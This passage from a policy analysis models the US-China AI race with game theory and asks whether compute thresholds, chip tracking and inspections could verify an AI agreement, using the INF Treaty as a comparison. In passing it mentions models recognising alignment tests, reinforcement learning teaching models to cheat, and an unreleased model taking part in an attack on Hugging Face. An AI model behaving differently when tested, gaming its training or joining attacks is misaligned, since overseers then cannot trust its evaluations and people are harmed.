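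A shared danger can also make a government hold back if waiting lowers the risk. In Tan's model, a system is more likely to be safe the longer its developers have spent on safety research. But the model compares deploying at a given moment with letting the rival deploy at that same moment, so holding back doesn't allow any more time for that research. Suppose instead that the rival needs several more months, and that by then the risk has fallen from 25% to 20%. With *C* at 100, the government should go first only if *V* is above 8, rather than 1.3.

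Tan accepts a version of this point. If monitoring shows that a rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader has time to weigh the danger properly. But a government that learns its rival is about to finish might rush out an unsafe system. The cancellation is therefore most convincing when two countries are level and close to finishing.

A government may also believe that its own system is safer than its rival's. Both sides can believe this, although at most one of them is right. If a government puts its own risk at 20% and the rival's at 30%, then *a* − *b* is negative, and the worse the catastrophe would be, the more reason the government has to hurry. With *C* at 100, this belief alone adds 10 to the value of deploying, enough to make the government deploy a system with no other value. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Elon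 Musk and Sam Altman have justified their companies' part in the race.

Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are some evidence against this, since the company paused without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But the pauses were short, and the company probably did not think they would make it lose the race, so they are weak evidence of what a government would do near the end of the race.

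### When rivals would rather hold back together

Tan's government is choosing while its rival is already racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, start earlier, when each of two countries can still choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. It receives *A* and the other receives *B*, which is smaller. If only one country accelerates, the other still has some chance *x* of being first, but less than half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *k*. Each country's payoffs are:

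| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | ½*A* + ½*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *k* |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *k* | ½*A* + ½*B* − *k* |

When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *k*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each accelerates whatever the other does. If the loss is larger, they are in a coordination game, and each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

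This can happen even when the expected loss is smaller than the full first-mover advantage. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%, being first is worth 80 more than being second. But accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by only 20 percentage points, which is worth 16, so an expected loss above 16 is enough.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates all of the risk and a second adds none, so *k* appears in both rows of the right-hand column and cancels, as it does for Tan. A country whose rival accelerates should therefore accelerate too, however bad the catastrophe. The two models give the same result once a rival is racing, and they differ because Tan leaves out the left-hand column.

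Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries profit from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably a long way off and steady development is profitable. A country then has more to lose by provoking a race, provided its rival can detect that it has sped up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, similarly finds that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

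Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the superpowers are already in something like the coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. Like AI Frontiers, they argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would be disastrous. They add that a rival might attack the project before it was finished, and that whoever did control the system could overthrow democracy at home. Anyone who accepts the case for racing therefore has an even stronger reason to prefer that nobody races. They illustrate this with the following payoffs:

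| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the result depends heavily on setting the value of holding back alone at zero. If that value were −50, because holding back alone meant permanent domination by the rival, the required chance would rise to about 86%. The assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage is what makes a mutual race so dangerous, but it would also make coming second that bad, and so makes it harder to trust a rival.

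Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than loss of control, it should build. An agreement would change this only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

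*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for restraint to make sense. In its model, two states can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a state wins after pausing, there is none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe does harm *C*.

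They find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each prefers to match the other, pausing if it pauses and racing if it races. In Safe Harmony, each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth, Subversion, can occur only when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

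For two equally advanced states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| | A state will pause if its rival pauses when *C* is above | A state will pause even if its rival races when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small advantages usually decide the race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value, small advantages usually decide the race | 0.8 | 5.9 |

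The states are in Preemption below the first threshold, in Trust between the two, and in Safe Harmony above the second. So if a state considers extinction ten times as bad as a safe win is good, it would pause in every row, whatever its rival did.

Here the catastrophe does not cancel out even when the rival races, because a state that pauses might still win and prevent the disaster. In the top row, the pausing state has about an 18% chance of winning. If it had no chance, *C* would cancel out as it does for Tan, and no catastrophe would be bad enough to make the state pause.

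The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction, and a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38–51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or nearly so. But those surveys covered the danger from AI in general, not how much racing adds to it. Using 5% instead of 15% raises the first threshold in the top row from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also assume that pausing carries no risk and that one of the two states still ends up with a safe superintelligence, both of which favour restraint. Two of the co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

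### Keeping pace with safety

Real developers can do more than race or stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking companies, not governments, that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

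There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both companies face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster permanently ends their profits. The hazard generally grows with the distance above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the hazard until safety catches up, because the existing models are still too powerful.

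A company's own progress increases its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress reduces them at a lower rate, *β*. Two level companies can both race, or they can pace themselves by moving along the threshold together at speed *g*. If one gets ahead, pacing usually requires it to wait for the other. Which of these outcomes is stable depends on the effective hazard, a single figure that summarises how dangerous a race starting at the threshold would be:

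| Effective hazard | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α* | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing |

The lower cut-off is the extra profit growth that each company gets when both race instead of pacing. If the danger is smaller than this, both companies prefer a race, so talks can achieve nothing. The upper cut-off is what a company gains by keeping up with a rival that is already racing. If the danger is greater than this, a leader would do better to slow down for a while on its own. A greater danger restrains these companies partly because the leader lowers the risk when it slows down, and partly because the company behind still earns something.

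In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is ½, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing. But the race continues, because a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start.

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier. If the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above the threshold, raising *g* from ½ to ¾ lowers the cut-offs to 0.25 and 0.5, and only pacing remains stable. However, if the companies stop pacing, they cannot always return to it. If safety is too far behind, the leader will not wait for it to catch up, because that would mean losing too much growth and spending too long in danger.

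Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments presumably care about their citizens' lives as well as profits, which should make restraint easier. But they also care more about relative power. If progress by both sides leaves neither better off, *α* and *β* are almost equal and the lower cut-off is close to zero. Restraint is then possible at almost any hazard, but a race is still possible up to the same upper cut-off as before. A pure contest for power would therefore often fall in the middle region, where the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

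All this assumes that each company can see what the other has built. In practice, a lab's best models may be known only to its own staff, like the unreleased one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. A company that breaks an understanding to pace can race unseen during this lag and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Its rival may then start racing too, but cannot undo the lead.

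In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough, and the limit depends on the danger. With the parameters above and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable lag is about three times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7. Pacing fails below the lower cut-off however short the lag, but can survive any lag above the upper one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies might gain by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, track their internal progress.

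Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see a rival speed up and respond, which gives each company a reason not to speed up. Armstrong and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they found that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model make only one choice after learning who is ahead, so they use the information to decide how many corners to cut.

Even this kind of transparency can backfire. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two companies that can each stop only once, permanently, and may not know whether the other is a fanatic that will never stop. In a simplified case where both would rather stop at once, low trust leads to disaster with certainty. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. With high trust, an endless race between two rational companies becomes very unlikely.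 Detecting faster that the other company has stopped helps if detection becomes fast enough, but a modest improvement can make things worse because each company may then keep going until it sees the other stop.

### What the models imply for arming while offering talks

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much the loser stands to lose. In Tan's model, the government that comes second gets almost nothing, so it has to race, whereas the second-placed company in Fudenberg and Koh's model stays in business. A government can influence which of these situations its rival thinks it is in. Saying that it wants permanent dominance gives the rival a reason to race at any level of danger, which supports Brundage and Werner's advice to reassure Beijing.

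Tan goes further and proposes sharing the benefits by treaty. In the example with a 25% risk and *C* at 100, the second country would need to receive about 49% of the value before the race stopped pushing governments to deploy too early. Either superpower seems unlikely to agree to that.

If the race has not already begun, arming can start it, because in a trust dilemma even a sincere rival will race once it believes the other side is racing. A government that builds at full speed while offering talks looks much like one that never intends to stop. If both governments build while offering talks, each may keep building until it sees the other stop, which is the problem *Racing to Ruin* describes.

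Fudenberg and Koh's later model suggests a better way to combine the two tracks. In one version, both companies advance only as fast as safety does, and each will race permanently if the other ever speeds up. This threat holds both back, so neither has to race in the meantime. NATO's policy was somewhat similar, because it gave Moscow four years to respond before any missiles arrived.

In the meantime, though, the United States could safely go on developing the missiles. Developing more capable AI models carries build risk, so a government that wanted to keep the threat of an AI race in reserve would have to rely on chips, data centres and skilled researchers instead. It would also have to detect that its rival had started racing before the rival's lead grew too large for a response to matter.

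## Can AI capabilities be counted and checked as missiles were?

If a government holds back and its rival does not, the government needs to find out in time to respond. NATO's ministers insisted on verifiable limits for this reason in 1979, and the INF Treaty gave the two superpowers more rights to check on each other than any earlier arms control agreement had. An agreement to limit frontier AI would need checks that give governments the same warning.

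### How inspectors checked the missiles

The treaty started from lists in which each government told the other how many missiles and launchers it had on 1 November 1987 and where it kept them. Together, the lists covered about 2,600 missiles and 1,100 launchers. In the text published by the U.S. Department of State, the American entry for Waldheide, a base near Heilbronn, shows 40 Pershing IIs and 36 launchers, and gives the latitude and longitude to the nearest second. Both governments had to update their lists every six months. When they moved a missile, they had to report the move within 48 hours of completing it.

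The negotiators also agreed in advance on what counted. A new ballistic missile's range was defined as the greatest distance over which its owner had tested it, and if one missile of a type fell under the treaty, they all did. A launch canister counted as a missile unless its owner could prove it held no missile. Inspectors therefore only had to recognise and count missiles, without judging how dangerous they were.

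In the summer of 1988 inspectors visited the listed bases to check the numbers, and they watched the missiles being destroyed over the next three years. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, for a total of 185. Satellites covered some of what inspectors could not see. For up to three years, either government could choose a base and ask the other to display the mobile long-range missiles there. The other government then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and bring the missiles outside.

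Factories were harder to check because the Soviet Union could keep building the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that looked much like the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore permanently watched the gates of the Votkinsk plant, where workers assembled SS-25s. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a radiation detector that could tell the two Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. They point out that nobody has a comparable physical measurement that would reveal a harmful AI system before it did harm.

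### What would inspectors count?

Capability is a poor unit for setting limits on AI, because test results depend on how the testers question a model and because, as METR's *Notes* reports, recent models are increasingly able to recognise tests of their alignment.

Two leading labs have recently discussed a simpler measure, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models' losses and use them in shared safety standards. Each lab could promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's figures, but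 warned that the measure does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

A model's loss can miss large gains in capability from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn to cheat.

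Loss would be even less useful to rival governments. Inspectors would have to run a model to measure its loss, so they would need access to it, and they would learn nothing about models the other side had hidden. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI used its own private code, which it would be very unlikely to share with a Chinese inspector.

Compute is easier to check because it requires large physical equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The biggest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, and take about two years to build. A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) therefore bases his plan for restraining AI on a compute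 threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model.

A compute threshold, like the INF Treaty's range limits, uses a stand-in for danger. Range worked as a stand-in because a missile that could fly 400 kilometres in 1988 could fly no farther in 1998. But the danger a developer can produce with a given amount of compute keeps growing.

### Why a compute threshold loses its meaning

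Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Other estimates also vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a reduction of about 2.7-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the reduction might be as large as 60-fold a year.

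Suppose two governments ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 32,000 of them would reach that limit in three months. The table shows how many H100s a developer would need in later years to train an equally capable model in the same time, using Epoch AI's central estimate and the two ends of its range.

| Years after the agreement | Twofold gain a year | Tenfold gain a year | Fiftyfold gain a year |
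|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 3,200 | 640 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 320 | 13 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 32 | fewer than 1 |

At the central rate, a developer could train such a model after two years with 1% of the permitted compute. A developer who used the full allowance could train a model that would have required 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the limit, when the agreement began. The governments could lower the threshold tenfold every year, but they would then have to inspect ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

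The table may exaggerate how fast this would happen under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the biggest improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. One estimate puts the total saving over a decade at 22,000-fold, but for very small runs it might be only twentyfold. A treaty that stopped runs from growing might therefore also slow efficiency gains. But the experiments behind this finding used no more than about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-millionth of the threshold in the example. Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better training data, which developers could keep improving under a cap.

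More recent evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Some of this acceleration may come from larger training runs, but it makes the older, lower estimates of efficiency gains look less safe as a basis for a treaty. Barnett concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well as on chips. Limits on research would be harder to verify, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm without a large data centre.

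Developers can also make a model more capable after training it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes methods that improve results by using more compute when running a model, for example by letting it reason for longer. A limit on training doesn't cover these methods. This matters less if the extra reasoning takes so much compute that only large data centres can provide it, because inspectors would already be watching those.

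Another way around a threshold is to split a training run among many sites, each too small to attract inspectors. Developers now have good reasons to train in a few big data centres, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a government trying to cheat would spread the work out, and suggest that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the heavy traffic that such training produces between sites, though a skilled adversary might be able to disguise that traffic.

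A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a more capable one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small early language model that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If a Chinese lab could do as well with the outputs of an American model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, its own run would need only 3 × 10²⁴. A treaty could count the American lab's compute towards the Chinese total, but inspectors would then have to find out where the Chinese lab's training data came from.

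A government that deleted every copy of a model would find it very hard to prove this to a rival. Barnett notes that the learned parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Inspectors would also have trouble preventing people from using a model, since one that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

After the dual-track decision, NATO built and deployed its missiles, then had them destroyed in front of Soviet inspectors. An AI agreement could not end that way, because a government that trained a dangerous model in order to bargain it away could not show that it had kept its side of the deal. The agreement would have to stop the training run, or at least detect it before it finished.

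### The checks that researchers have proposed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm that a country is using its declared chips as it says and that it has no large undeclared projects. It describes six "layers" of verification that could do this: security features inside chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement alone, so a country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all of them.

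Verification would start with an inventory of chips. Governments would report what they own, and inspectors would visit to confirm the reports or track new chips from the factory. They would then check that the chips stayed in place. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. New chips should be fairly easy to track because few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to account for, since smuggled ones leave no reliable records and governments may refuse to open military sites.

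Inspectors can check declared data centres with existing methods, by counting the chips and installing cameras to see that nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if the host country agreed. But a count shows only how much computing a site could do, and inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for.

One crude solution is to make the site incapable of large training runs. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip answering users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The site could then serve customers but not train a large model efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment and would not require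 inspectors to see any code. Switching the chips off would be simpler, but their owner would lose all the income from them.

If a data centre is going to keep training models, inspectors need records that its owner cannot secretly alter. The proposed method is a kind of bookkeeping:

1. The data centre logs the work that its chips do.
2. Inspectors repeat a sample of that work on separate computers that both countries trust, and check that the results match.
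3. Power meters or other sensors show roughly how much work the whole site did.
4. Inspectors subtract the work they have confirmed from the total. What is left must be too little for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors would have little margin for error. The forbidden run in the earlier example would use about 2% of the Memphis data centre's capacity over three months, so to rule it out, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of that capacity. If training became ten times as efficient, an equally capable model would take 0.2%, and they would have to account for more than 99.8%.

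This bookkeeping was still at the research stage in July 2025, when Baker and colleagues listed the trusted computers among the things still to be built. Researchers also needed better ways to catch fake records designed to pass a partial check, and to handle AI calculations that do not always give exactly the same result twice.

Chips might eventually provide the evidence themselves. Some already have security features that block unapproved software or hide data from the machine's operator. A chip with stronger features could produce a signed record of its work. It could also prove roughly where it was by replying to servers around the world, since a fast enough reply would show that it was near the server that received it. Each chip would sign its messages with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could fake both kinds of evidence. China would also have to trust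 chips designed by American companies. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure older chips might have to be replaced.

Adding separate devices to existing chips would avoid the need to replace the chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of these devices in less than two years. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the design and manufacture of suitable network taps as an open problem.

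Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and past cases give some reason to rely on them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to find. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002. But both programmes had been running for years by then, and a warning that late would be useless for AI.

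A secret AI project would need skilled researchers, and there are few enough of them that rivals might notice if several disappeared from public view. Secret projects will be harder to detect if AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a lab is doing. Baker and colleagues consider the methods that rely on people the most readily available, but cannot say how well these would work against a determined state. They expect that states could evade the technical methods until much more research has been done.

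### Why countries refuse inspections that would work

Governments often refuse checks that are feasible, so better instruments would not be enough. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this as a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own country win a war or an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman's model gives a minimum level of monitoring. A state under an agreement can try to arm secretly at a cost of *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ* and brings a gain of *G*. If it fails, monitors detect it with probability *τ*. The state loses the benefits of the agreement, *S*, if monitors catch it or if it succeeds, since its new weapons then become obvious. Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, the state will comply if:

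[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors need to catch at least 22% of failed attempts. If the chance is 20%, they need to catch about 63%. A technology that a cheat can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, and in this respect AI is a harder case than missiles.

There is also a maximum amount of monitoring that a state will accept. If monitoring reveals too much, the monitoring side may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, so the other side will not let inspectors in. An agreement is possible only if the minimum amount of monitoring is below this maximum. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, two states could always find an acceptable arrangement, however tempting it was to cheat.

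The cases Coe and Vaynman examine fit this well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed searches of his palaces even though he had given up his weapons programmes by 1996. He feared, with good reason, that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him.

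The INF talks ran into the same conflict. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet officers could walk around American weapons factories. By 1987 they had settled for permanent monitoring at one Soviet factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed no details of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals' secrecy hid waste and incompetence more than anything of military value.

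The conflict between inspection and secrecy is severe in AI data centres, where the same chips may serve customers, train a company's next model and analyse intelligence. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats this mixture of uses as a general obstacle to arms control. An inspector with access to a chip's memory might also be able to copy the model. Missile inspectors never posed this danger, since a Soviet officer could learn something about a Pershing II by looking at it but couldn't take the missile away.

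### Three inspections or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the example of a dispute from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

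Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a scientific calculation, and the science left plenty of room for argument. A country could, for instance, muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavern. Opponents of a ban treated this as proof that nobody could verify one, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavern unnoticed.

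Daley expects the same argument over AI, and he thinks the problems of verification will make one another worse. He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size, so that each has warning of what the other is doing, but that caps nothing. In his scenario, fear of espionage leads each government to restrict what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, and more access increases the fear of espionage.

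Better technology can increase the risk that verification exposes secrets. An AI system that is good at spotting forbidden training runs in a set of records will also be good at extracting other secrets from them. It might work out how often a lab runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same records a few years later with better systems.

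Daley's argument is a prediction about agreements that don't exist yet, and the INF talks suggest that the process can also work in reverse. Narrower inspections made both governments less afraid of spying, which made the remaining doubt easier for each to accept. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic political upheaval can also make agreements possible, including some with intensive inspections, and the change in Soviet policy under Gorbachev seems to fit that argument.

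But the INF solution depended on a simple yes-or-no question, whether a missile was of the banned type. Daley wants AI researchers to develop checks that work in the same way, confirming compliance while revealing as little else as possible and letting the inspected country see exactly what data the inspectors took. He cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks. That work did not test a whole inspection system against a hostile state, and Daley says it is conjecture that such a system could succeed.

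He also wants the two countries to test possible methods together before their negotiating positions harden, as scientists did for nuclear tests. That work took two decades. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a compute threshold would be almost meaningless long before then.

### What could inspectors verify today?

The most hopeful case comes from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for missiles, nuclear materials or nuclear tests. There were at most a few serious attempts to cheat, and the systems detected them all. Governments also accepted surprisingly intrusive measures. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which is arguably more sensitive than the address of a data centre.

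Baker concluded that two preparations would make the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI chips no harder than those governments had managed before. Engineers would need to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Governments would also need to set up an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers to expand it quickly. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. International nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

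This record is encouraging but incomplete, because it leaves out any violations that nobody discovered. The weaker systems also failed badly, most notably in Iraq, which came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection. Even a good system lasts only as long as governments want it. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty lapsed in August 2019 after the United States accused Russia of violating it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, after Russia had stopped inspections in August 2022.

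Baker's comparison also depends on technology that did not exist in 2023 and was still unfinished in 2025. Scher and Thiergart propose getting around the delay by letting inspectors see more when their instruments are poor. They think governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement very soon if they had enough political will. That may be true, but Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that wide access is what rivals are least likely to grant.

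With the host's permission, inspectors could now count the chips in a declared data centre and check whether they are switched off and whether their connections are too slow for a large training run. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a gigawatt data centre during the two years it took to build. But inspectors could not reliably tell what a working data centre was computing without seeing its owner's secrets, and no government could confidently rule out that its rival had a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips.

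Those abilities might support a short-term agreement to pause the largest training runs, with the chips switched off or their connections restricted. An agreement to declare large runs would be easier to accept but harder to check, because the data centres would still be working. Neither would give the assurance that the INF Treaty did, because both governments could expect that a missile they had counted and destroyed would never threaten them again.

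## What changes when the technology is commercial and has civilian uses?

The two governments that signed the INF Treaty owned every missile it covered. Private companies had built the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile, but only for the US government. When Reagan agreed to give the missiles up, the US Army and Air Force withdrew and destroyed them, and few people outside the arms industry lost income.

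An American president who made a similar deal on frontier AI would be giving up private companies' property. The companies build models to sell, and customers use the same model to write software, look for new medicines or analyse intelligence. The build-up therefore continues without the government deciding that it should, and stopping it would cost far more than scrapping the missiles did.

### A build-up that no government ordered

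NATO's ministers decided how many missiles to deploy and when, so they could offer to change both. Nobody in Washington sets such figures for AI. By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

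Announced data centres are not always built. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion partnership between OpenAI and several investors. According to Dodge and Hochberg, its spending was well behind schedule by July 2026.

Private investment makes it easier for a government to arm. NATO had to persuade several reluctant parliaments to accept its missiles, while the United States gets much of its AI build-up without a vote. But a government can only offer to halt a build-up that it controls. Before AI talks planned for September 2026, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. The Center for American Progress reports that the post demanded that the United States first prove that any rules would bind its own companies.

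Restraint would also mean giving up some of the benefits of AI, which the example of build risk earlier left out. Suppose that building more capable models brings a country civilian benefits worth *B*, whatever its rival does. Building then pays if:

*q*(1 − *r*)(*L* − *rC*) + *B* > (1 − *q*)*rC*

As before, *q* is the chance that the rival races, *r* is the build risk, *L* is the loss from being unarmed against a racing rival (40), and *C* is the loss in a catastrophe (100).

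| Build risk *r* | Threshold for *q* with no civilian benefits | With *B* = 5 | With *B* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 14% | 0% |
| 25% | 69% | 55% | 41% |

If the build risk is 10% and the benefits are worth 10, even the slightest suspicion of the rival justifies building. These benefits should include only what a country would lose by not developing more capable models, since it could keep using its existing ones. Even so, a government that pauses development has to explain to voters why they are going without better medicines, a problem no government faced with the Pershing II.

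Companies have less reason than governments to worry about a catastrophe. A government has to count its citizens' lives as possible losses, but a company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If racing adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe for a company worth $1 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is $10 billion, so on purely financial grounds any larger gain justifies racing. Executives and engineers also want to stay alive, as the letter on pacing suggests, but they work for companies whose investors expect a return.

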